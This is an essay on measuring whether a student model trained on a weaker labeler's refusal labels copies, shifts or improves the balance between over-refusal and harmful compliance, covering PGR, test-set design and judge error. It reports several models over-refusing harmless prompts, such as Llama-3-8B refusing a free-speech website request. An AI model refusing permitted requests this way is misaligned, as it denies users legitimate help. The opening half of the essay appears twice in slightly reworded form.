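# Measuring whether a strong student copies, shifts or improves its labeler's safety trade-off

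## The training setup, the two kinds of error and the possible outcomes

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model learns a task from labels that a less capable model wrote. A label is a judgment about one example, such as whether a film review is positive, which of two replies is better, or whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Developers use refusal labels to teach language models which requests to refuse, and another model can write these labels instead of a person. That model will mark some harmless requests for refusal and let some harmful ones through. A stronger model that trains on its labels may end up with the same balance of errors, make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, or make fewer of both. An evaluator who looks at a single score often cannot tell which of these happened.

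### Learning from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the standard setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Companies steer chatbots largely through human feedback. People rate the replies, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. Burns and colleagues worried about a model that writes a million lines of intricate code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge safe. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human rater and a larger one in place of the model whose work humans can't reliably judge.

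The procedure, for a task with yes-or-no answers, runs as follows.

1. Take examples with gold labels, meaning reference judgments that owe nothing to either model, and split them in half.
2. Train the weaker model on the first half. This is the labeler.
3. Have the labeler judge the second half, and keep its judgments, errors included, as training labels.
4. Train the stronger model on those labels. This is the student.
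5. Train another copy of the stronger model on gold labels. This is the ceiling, an estimate of what the stronger model can do when nobody misleads it.
6. Score all three against gold labels on fresh test examples.

The headline result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between labeler and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

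If the labeler scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its labeler gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its labeler gets a negative number.

The number might never rise above 0, because training rewards the student for agreeing with the labeler even when the labeler is wrong. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate the labeler perfectly. They hope for a better result because of pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. If the student already has a fairly good idea of what a harmful request is, the labels only need to draw out that knowledge, and the student need not learn the labeler's mistakes.

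Early results varied by task. With GPT-4 as the student and a labeler at the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language-classification tasks. On reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The reward-modeling result is more worrying for safety, because developers use preference labels to shape a chatbot's behavior. Burns and colleagues also note that their setup may overstate how well future students would do. A future model trained on human writing may predict human mistakes far more easily than their large models predicted the mistakes of small ones, which would make it more likely to copy them.

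Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week tuning known methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. One of the agents' best methods brought no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues turn every task into a yes-or-no classification and judge success by one PGR score.

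A single score is defensible for preferences between two replies. The order of the replies is arbitrary, so picking A when B was better is the same mistake as picking B when A was better. But refusing a harmless request and helping with a harmful one are different mistakes, and they hurt different people.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused a request for help creating a website for "debatable content" with a focus on freedom of speech. The request comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts look risky. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, cites the refusal as a false alarm.

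The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives harmful help. A model can also answer a harmful request harmlessly, for instance by talking the user out of the plan, so not every answer to a harmful request counts as harmful compliance. Together the two rates make up the model's operating point. On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas measured 11.12% over-refusal and 0.30% harmful compliance for Llama-3-8B, and 0.26% and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts, more than any other model in the audit, but still gave harmful help on 11.70% of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models the correlation between the two rates was about −0.03, so ranking these models by how often they refuse would reveal almost nothing about their safety.

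Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 and refuses everything above a decision threshold. A weak labeler might give the website request 0.45 and give 0.35 to a politely worded request for help finding the new address of an ex-partner who has cut off contact. With the threshold at 0.3 it refuses both requests, which wrongs the person with the website. With the threshold at 0.5 it helps with both, which endangers the ex-partner. At 0.4 it makes both errors, refusing the website request and helping find the address. No threshold gets both right, because the labeler scores the harmless request as more harmful than the dangerous one. A stronger model might score the website at 0.2 and the address at 0.6, and then any threshold between those scores gets both right.

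Over thousands of requests, each threshold gives a model one operating point. The best points the model can reach by varying its threshold form its frontier. Changing the threshold moves the model along that frontier, but to reach a better frontier the model must rank the requests better.

Most chat models have no explicit score or dial of this sort, but their operating points still move. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the same weights in two settings. With no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before a conversation), the model refused 0% of the harmless requests and gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful ones, so harmful compliance was 5.33%. With the prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, over-refusal rose to 0.34% and harmful compliance fell to 0.47%. The prompt seems to have made the model more ready to refuse,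 but it may also have helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Two points are too few to separate these explanations.

Al Hasan and Biswas also draw a "Pareto frontier", but theirs compares different models. It consists of the models that no other model in the audit beats on both rates at once. Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.80% and 0.16%, beats Llama-3-8B on both. A single operating point doesn't show Llama-3-8B's own frontier, so we can't tell whether it could match Qwen-2.5-7B at a different threshold.

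### Where a student can end up

The following invented numbers give each outcome a definite form.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 20% | 20% |
| Ceiling | 5% | 5% |
| Copying student | 20% | 20% |
| Shifted student | 10% | 34.4% |
| Improved student | 10% | 10% |
| Improved and shifted student | 4% | 20% |

A student that copies its labeler makes each kind of error at the same rate as the labeler, so the balance between the two kinds is unchanged. Equal rates do not prove that the two models err on the same requests, which requires comparing their responses request by request.

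The shifted student refuses half as many harmless requests as the labeler, which a user might well call an improvement, but it also complies with more harmful ones. Its harmful compliance rate of 34.4% is what the labeler itself would have reached if someone had raised its threshold until over-refusal fell to 10%. (The calculation assumes that the scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width.) Raising the labeler's threshold would therefore have achieved the same result without the stronger model.

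At the same 10% over-refusal, the improved student helps with only 10% of harmful requests, so it must be on a better frontier. The improved and shifted student is on almost the same curve as the improved student, but its whole advantage over the labeler is in lower over-refusal. A test of harmful compliance alone would therefore show no progress over the labeler, while a test of over-refusal alone would rank this student above the ceiling.

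The student's frontier can also be worse than the labeler's, which is a fourth possible outcome besides copying, shifting and improving. For example, a student might have 5% over-refusal and 60% harmful compliance. If the labeler's threshold were raised until it also had 5% over-refusal, it would comply with about 48.5% of harmful requests. The student is therefore worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones, as well as more permissive than the labeler was at its original threshold.

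Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found reasons to expect either a trade or an improvement. They collected separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness and used them to train preference models, which score replies. A model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models trained on a mixture did better on both, and their performance depended less on the exact proportions. A more capable model can therefore achieve a better trade-off. The labels came from people, though, so these experiments don't show how much of a weaker model's bias a stronger one adopts.

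Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why a student can do better or worse than its labeler. In their theory, a student inherits the part of the labeler's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct a case in which the student drops one component of the labeler's answers. The student's squared error is lower than the labeler's by 3 if that component was a mistake, and higher by 1 if it was correct. Both models make the same predictions in either situation, so telling the two apart requires some gold labels, however much unlabeled data is available. The theorems cover linear learners, not the fine-tuning of a whole language model. Also, a much stronger student should be able to represent almost everything its labeler can express, which makes this route to a worse frontier less likely in practice. I think distribution shift, where the student receives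 requests unlike those on which the labeler was reliable, is a more likely cause.

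## The training setup, the two kinds of error and the possible outcomes

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model learns a task from labels written by a less capable model. A label is a judgment about one example, such as whether a film review is positive, which of two replies is better, or whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Developers use refusal labels to teach language models which requests to refuse, and another model can write these labels in place of a person. That model will wrongly mark some harmless requests for refusal and let some harmful ones through. A stronger model trained on its labels may end up with the same balance of errors, trade one kind of error for the other, or make fewer of both. An evaluator who looks at a single score often cannot tell which of these happened.

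### Learning from a weaker model

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the standard setup. Companies steer chatbots largely by having people rate replies and then training the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. Burns and colleagues worried about a model that writes a million lines of intricate code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge safe. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human rater and a larger one in place of the model whose work people can't reliably rate.

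The procedure, for a task with yes-or-no answers, runs as follows.

1. Take examples with gold labels, meaning reference judgments that owe nothing to either model, and split them in half.
2. Train the weaker model on the first half. This is the labeler.
3. Have the labeler judge the second half, and keep its judgments, errors included, as training labels.
4. Train the stronger model on those labels. This is the student.
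5. Train another copy of the stronger model on gold labels. This is the ceiling, an estimate of what the stronger model can do when nobody misleads it.
6. Score all three against gold labels on fresh test examples.

The headline result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between labeler and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

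If the labeler scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that scores the same as its labeler has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its labeler has a negative PGR.

The number might never rise above 0, because training rewards the student for agreeing with the labeler, even when the labeler is wrong. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate the labeler perfectly. They hope that pretraining, the long first pass over huge amounts of text, helps the student do better. If the student already has a decent notion of what a harmful request is, the labels only need to bring out that notion, and the student need not learn the labeler's mistakes.

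In early results with GPT-4 as the student and a labeler at the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language-classification tasks. On reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The lower figure is more worrying for safety work because developers use preference labels to shape a chatbot's behavior. Burns and colleagues also warn that the setup may make students look better than they would in practice. A future model trained on a lot of human writing may predict human mistakes more easily than their large models predicted the mistakes of small ones, which would make it more likely to copy them.

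Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week tuning known methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. One of the agents' best methods produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues turn every task into a yes-or-no classification and judge success by one PGR score.

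A single score is defensible for preferences between two replies. The order of the replies is arbitrary, so picking A when B was better is the same mistake as picking B when A was better. But refusing a harmless request and helping with a harmful one are different mistakes, and they harm different people.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused a request for help creating a website for "debatable content" with a focus on freedom of speech. The request comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts look risky. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) cites the refusal as a false alarm in its audit of 21 open models.

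The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives harmful help. Some answers to harmful requests don't count as harmful compliance, because a model can answer harmlessly, for instance by talking the user out of the plan. A model's operating point is its over-refusal rate together with its harmful compliance rate. On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas measured 11.12% over-refusal and 0.30% harmful compliance for Llama-3-8B, and 0.26% and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts, the highest rate in the audit, and still gave harmful help on 11.70% of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models the correlation between the two rates was about −0.03, so how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost no guide to its safety.

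Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 and refuses everything above a threshold. It receives the website request and a politely worded request for help finding the new address of an ex-partner who has cut off contact. A weak labeler might score the website request at 0.45 and the address request at 0.35. With the threshold at 0.3, it refuses both, which wrongs the person with the website. At 0.5, it helps with both, which endangers the ex-partner. At 0.4, it refuses the website request and helps with the address request, so it gets both wrong. No threshold gets both right, because the labeler scores the harmless request as more harmful than the dangerous one. A stronger model might score the website request at 0.2 and the address request at 0.6, in which case any threshold between the two scores gets both right.

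Over thousands of requests, each threshold gives a model one operating point, and the best points it can reach as the threshold varies form its frontier. Changing the threshold only moves the model along this frontier, so it must rank the requests better to reach a better frontier.

Most chat models have no explicit dial of this sort, but their operating points still move. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the same weights with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). Without one, the model refused 0% of the harmless requests and gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful ones (5.33% harmful compliance). With the prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, over-refusal rose to 0.34% and harmful compliance fell to 0.47%. The prompt seems to have made the model readier to refuse, but it may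 also have helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Two points are too few to separate these explanations.

Al Hasan and Biswas also draw a "Pareto frontier", but theirs compares different models. It consists of those that no other model in the audit beats on both rates. Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.80% and 0.16%, beats Llama-3-8B on both. A single operating point doesn't trace Llama's own frontier, so it doesn't show whether Llama could match Qwen at a different threshold.

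### Where a student can end up

The following invented numbers give each outcome a definite form.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 20% | 20% |
| Ceiling | 5% | 5% |
| Copying student | 20% | 20% |
| Shifted student | 10% | 34.4% |
| Improved student | 10% | 10% |
| Improved and shifted student | 4% | 20% |

A student that copies its labeler has the same rates of both kinds of error as the labeler. Equal rates do not prove that the two err on the same requests, which requires an item-by-item comparison.

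The shifted student refuses half as many harmless requests as its labeler, which a user might well call an improvement, but its harmful compliance rises to 34.4%. The labeler would have reached the same rate if someone had raised its threshold until over-refusal fell to 10%, assuming that the scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The stronger model therefore adds nothing here that adjusting the labeler's threshold could not have achieved.

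At the same 10% over-refusal, the improved student helps with only 10% of harmful requests, so it must be on a better frontier. The improved and shifted student is on almost the same curve, but its whole advantage takes the form of less over-refusal. Measuring only harmful compliance would show no progress over the labeler, while measuring only over-refusal would put this student ahead of the ceiling.

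A student's frontier can also be worse than its labeler's. For example, a student might refuse 5% of harmless requests and comply with 60% of harmful ones. If the labeler also refused 5% of harmless requests, after its threshold was raised, it would comply with about 48.5% of harmful ones. The student has become more permissive than its labeler and also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

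*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to expect either a trade or an improvement. The researchers collected separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness and used them to train preference models, which score replies. A model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. With mixed training data, larger models did better on both qualities and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Greater capability can therefore improve the frontier. Because the labels came from people, however, these experiments don't show how much of a weaker model's bias a stronger one adopts.

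Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why a student can do better or worse than its labeler. In their theory, a student inherits the part of the labeler's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct a case in which the student drops one component of the labeler's answers. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the labeler's if that component was a mistake, and 1 higher if it was correct. Each model's predictions are the same in both situations, so gold labels are needed to tell them apart, however much unlabeled data is available.

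Their theorems cover linear learners, not the fine-tuning of a whole language model. A much stronger student should also be able to express nearly everything its labeler can, so this route to a worse frontier is less likely in practice. Distribution shift, where the data differ from what the labeler learned on, is a more plausible cause. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels under such a shift could destabilize the student's learning.

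### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all requests, harmless and harmful, that a model handles correctly, so it depends on how many of each the test set contains. Here are the same models on three test sets, along with the student whose frontier got worse.

| Model | 10% of requests harmful | 50% harmful | 90% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and copying student | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
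| Ceiling | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Shifted student | 87.6% | 77.8% | 68.0% |
| Improved student | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Improved and shifted student | 94.4% | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| Student with a worse frontier | 89.5% | 67.5% | 45.5% |

When 10% of requests are harmful, which is if anything a high share for ordinary traffic, the student with the worse frontier scores within half a point of the improved one. Their PGRs are 0.63 and 0.67. From those numbers alone, a researcher would report that both students had closed about two thirds of the gap, even though one gives harmful help six times as often as the other. When 90% of requests are harmful, the student that is both improved and shifted is barely distinguishable from a copy of its labeler.

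*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model rates damaged buildings, describes the same problem in the opposite direction. If a benchmark contains many buildings that deserve a Red rating, a model that assigns Red more readily can become more accurate even though its ability to tell the buildings apart stays the same or declines.

Burns and colleagues balanced the test sets for their language tasks, with equal numbers of examples in each class, so that guessing scores 50%. On a balanced set, the shifted student scores below its labeler, but an improved student may score no higher than a copy. For example, a student with 4% over-refusal and 36% harmful compliance would score exactly 80%, the same as a copy of the labeler, so its PGR would be 0. Yet its frontier is better, because the labeler at 4% over-refusal would comply with nearly 53% of harmful requests.

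Accuracy reflects both how well a model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer, and how readily it refuses, but doesn't separate the two. Signal-detection theory measures them separately, as sensitivity (d') and criterion (c). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies both measures to language models' decisions about when to act.

Other single figures have the same defect. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Raising the old filter's threshold could produce a drop of that size, and so could making the filter better at recognizing dangerous biology. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many harmful requests got through before and after the change, judged independently of the filter.

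## Building a test set with gold labels for both helpfulness and harm

Scoring a student by its agreement with the labeler counts each labeler mistake it corrects as an error. This is the easiest way to score a student, because the labeler has already judged thousands of requests, but it can rank a copy of the labeler above a more accurate student. Suppose the labeler misjudges 200 of 1,000 requests. A student that reproduces all of the labeler's judgments scores 100%, while a student that judges every request correctly scores 80%.

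da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, kept the two roles apart. They trained small classifiers to flag harmful prompts on ordinary processors. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, labeled their roughly 97,000 training prompts but none of the 6,361 test prompts, whose labels came from the datasets that supplied them. In this study the labeler is larger than its students, the reverse of the weak-to-strong setup, but the need for independent labels is the same in both directions.

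One student with half a billion parameters wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless test prompts and missed 29.2% of the harmful ones, compared with 4.8% and 26.4% for Llama Guard. A moved threshold would produce this pattern of fewer false alarms and more misses, though the difference in false alarms is only six prompts. Scoring the student against Llama Guard's own labels would not have shown these differences in error rates.

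Their benchmark still has two weaknesses. da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the labeler because it beat other candidates on that same benchmark, which slightly inflates its score. They also mapped each dataset's categories onto their own without checking the result against human judgment. They argue that a systematic error in the mapping would affect all models alike and leave the ranking unchanged, but that holds only if no model shares the error. If the labeler shares it, a student scores higher by copying the mistake than by correcting it.

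### Choosing the requests

A test set needs harmless requests that a model might refuse. Ordinary harmless requests are of little use because models answer nearly all of them.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that reacts to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong, whatever its refusal threshold. But the questions are single sentences, and by 2024 they were too easy for good models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B answered almost all of the harmless ones properly.

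Cui and colleagues automated the work and produced 80,000 prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote openly harmful requests and then rewrote each as five requests meant to look risky but be harmless. Three other models voted on every rewrite, and the benchmark includes those that a majority judged safe. Measured against expert labels, the vote accepted 16% of the unsafe prompts and rejected 4% of the safe ones. If 10% of the rewrites were harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts labeled harmless would be harmful. That would exceed the share of these prompts that DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B refused, which was 0.26% and 0.80%. A model that refuses so few may lose points mainly for refusing requests that it ought to refuse.

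The labels are less accurate for the rejected prompts, which went into a separate toxic set. On the same assumption, the vote would reject 84 harmful and 36 harmless prompts out of every 1,000 rewrites, so 30% of the rejected prompts would be mislabeled. Cui and colleagues recovered some of the harmless ones by having an unmoderated model answer the rejected prompts and checking whether the answers were safe.

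OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, chosen because several leading models refused them. If the labeler was one of those models, its over-refusal rate on the subset is high by construction, and almost any student will look like an improvement.

For harmful requests, it is safer to start with ones that people deliberately wrote to be harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful behaviors for *HarmBench*, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Of the 400 that are text only, 100 are requests for copyrighted text, which an evaluator interested in dangerous help might report separately. Another 100 come with background material, such as a voter's profile and a request for an email persuading her that ballot boxes were stuffed. A search engine is little help with a request like that, so a model's answer makes more difference.

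HarmBench's requests have no harmless counterparts, though, and differ in style from OR-Bench's. A model could tell the two sets apart partly by style, which would make its frontier look better than it is. XSTest's matched pairs guard against this but are few, and Röttger and colleagues warn that their unsafe questions are not a comprehensive safety test. A reasonable compromise is to use all three benchmarks and report each separately.

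### Keeping the sets apart

The ceiling should train on the same half of the data as the student, so that the two differ only in their labels. The evaluator also needs a validation set for choosing thresholds and deciding when to stop training, and a separate test set that is used for neither.

The validation set must contain both harmful and harmless prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left every threshold at 0.5 because their validation set had no harmless prompts. Tuning the thresholds on it would have favored flagging more and more prompts, with no penalty for false alarms.

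Duplicates between training and test data inflate scores, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues deleted the training copy whenever a prompt appeared in both. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so all five OR-Bench rewrites of one harmful request belong in the same split. Both halves of an XSTest pair also belong together. HarmBench has an official split of 100 validation and 410 test behaviors, and Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on anything semantically identical to a test behavior. Even so, public benchmarks often end up in training data. The corpus that Llama Guard labeled for the small classifiers includes HarmBench, so HarmBench is useless for testing them.

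### Labeling responses

If the student only outputs "refuse" or "answer", gold labels on the requests are enough. If it is a chatbot, someone also has to classify its replies. Al Hasan and Biswas use three classes: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Safe compliance includes replies that correct a harmful premise.

Many evaluations count every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. The example below shows how this affects the results for a hypothetical labeler and student, each given 100 harmful requests.

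| Model | Refuses | Answers safely | Gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Student | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The student gives harmful help half as often as its labeler. With two classes, its measured harm rate is 40%, double the labeler's 20%.

The choice of classes may also explain a conflict between two studies. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The studies tested different models and selections of prompts, but they also defined safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals on both axes, so a model that refuses more of everything scores higher on both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, which a model can avoid without refusing.

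Compliance and harmfulness can move in opposite directions as a model trains. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on general instructions and tested them on harmful questions after each of five passes through the data. One classifier judged whether the model had complied, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether the reply was harmful. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness because some replies were safe without being refusals. In the smallest model, a one-billion-parameter Llama, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth pass while compliance rose overall, so anyone tracking only refusals would have concluded that training was making the model more dangerous.

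Harm classifiers can misclassify incoherent replies as harmful. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, and the measured harm rate of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.01% to 48.74%. A student trained only on one-word refusal labels could fail in the same way when asked for a full reply, so evaluators should count incoherent replies separately.

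A reply can also open with a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and then give the harmful instructions anyway. *WildGuard* (2024) labels prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately, so an annotator can mark such a reply as both a refusal and harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that combining these labels into one safe-or-unsafe verdict loses information.

Written rules help with these mixed cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a response as compliance if it gives the requested instructions after a disclaimer or includes the harmful specifics in a fictional story. It counts an on-topic reply without actionable details as refusal, though "safe compliance" would be a better label in a test set with three classes.

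Scoring responses to harmless requests also requires a rule for partial refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of their harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport before suggesting ways to do it. Counting partial refusals raises its over-refusal rate from 38% to 59.6%. The evaluator should decide whether to count them before seeing any results and apply the same rule to labeler, student and ceiling.

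### Two labels for each preference pair

A single preference label doesn't record why one reply is better than the other. In the earlier example, a user asks for an ex-partner's new address. One reply explains how to search property records, and the other declines and suggests writing through a lawyer. The first does more of what the user asked, and the second is less dangerous. If a labeler prefers the second, nobody can tell from the label whether the reason was the lower danger or the usefulness of suggesting a lawyer.

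*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset of human preferences, has one label for which of two replies is more helpful and another for which is more harmful. It also indicates whether a reply is harmless in itself, which matters because the less harmful of the two may still be dangerous.

Separate questions also produce more consistent answers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. About a third of the separate judgments still differed, so one annotator's label per pair is a weak gold standard.

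Pairs in which one reply is more helpful and the other is safer reveal the most about a model's trade-off. When one reply is both more helpful and safer, choosing it shows that the model can recognize a good reply, but not how it would weigh helpfulness against safety. A test set should include enough conflicting pairs to score them separately.

### How much depends on the benchmark and the judge

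Al Hasan and Biswas ran their 21 models on the benchmarks OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen has roughly 250,000 prompts about demographic groups, half of them toxic, while BOLD has harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. The models produced more than 7.1 million responses. Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also acted as judges, sorting the responses into the three classes. These are some of the rates from the Llama judge.

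| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.93% | 0.22% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 1.32% | 0.02% |
| Jais-7B | 3.07% | 14.86% | 31.44% | 2.38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% | 0.05% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 7.97% | 0.01% |

A student that improves on its labeler on one set of prompts may look no better, or worse, on another. Mistral-7B looks dangerous on OR-Bench and almost perfectly safe on ToxiGen. Jais-7B refuses ten times as many harmless prompts on one of these benchmarks as on the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Llama model on school mathematics and found it less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another.

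Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between the Llama and Qwen judges' rates was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate at 8.61% and the Qwen judge put it at 8.71%, but their figures for its harmful compliance were 0.11% and 1.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the disagreement to indirect help, partial disclaimers and answers that open with a safety warning. Very low rates probably contribute too, since a few odd verdicts can change the ranking of models that rarely give harmful help.

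One of the two researchers inspected 50 XSTest responses on which the judges had disagreed, but the reported results are inconsistent and don't show which judge was right. The researcher reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 responses and with the Qwen judge on 41. If each response has one right label, at most one judge can be right about each, so the two counts should total no more than 50. The audit also reports that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to inspect.

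High raw agreement can also be misleading. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judge models gave the same verdict on unsafe compliance for 95.2% of responses, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 (1 is perfect). Most responses were safe, so the judges could agree on nearly all of them and still differ on a good share of the unsafe ones. The main judge agreed more closely with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses. A simple search for refusal phrases missed most of the unsafe responses.

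In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found LLM judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. An evaluator should therefore check the judge against human judgments on each topic in the test set, and shouldn't use the labeler or the student as the judge.

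### When people disagree about the gold label

Better judge models would remove only part of their disagreement with people. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that process sound and images, examined 39 responses on which a panel of judge models and a panel of people disagreed about harm. It attributed 61.5% of the cases to borderline severity, 25.6% to cultural context and 12.8% to errors by the judge models.

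People also disagree with each other. When annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset released with WildGuard, 27.5% of the prompts switched between harmful and harmless. A student that departs from the original labels on such prompts may be right.

Dropping every disputed item changes the result. Annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525 prompt-response pairs in *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people. The harm rate was 17.5% among the pairs they agreed on, and 23.6% overall after another rater settled the disputes. The disputed items were harmful more often than the rest, and a labeler and a stronger student are also likely to differ on such items.

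The right way to handle a disputed label depends on why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes operational failures, ambiguous policies and differences in values. An operational failure, such as judging the prompt when the task was to judge the response, can be fixed by relabeling the item. If the policy is ambiguous, the evaluator can write a clearer rule and relabel the affected items. Neither remedy works when people hold different values, for instance about how much sexual information is acceptable. In that case, the evaluator should report the student's rates under each view and check whether the comparison with the labeler changes.

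### How judge errors bias the comparison

Suppose a judge flags a share *h* of the harmful answers, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the responses that contain no harmful help. The harmful compliance rate it reports will be

judged rate = *f* + (*h* − *f*) × true rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn this around to recover the true rate:

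true rate = (judged rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

They estimate *h* and *f* from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labeled.

If *h* is 90% and *f* is 10%, a labeler with 20% harmful compliance gets a judged rate of 26%, and a student with 10% gets 18%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the order is still right, and the correction recovers the true rates.

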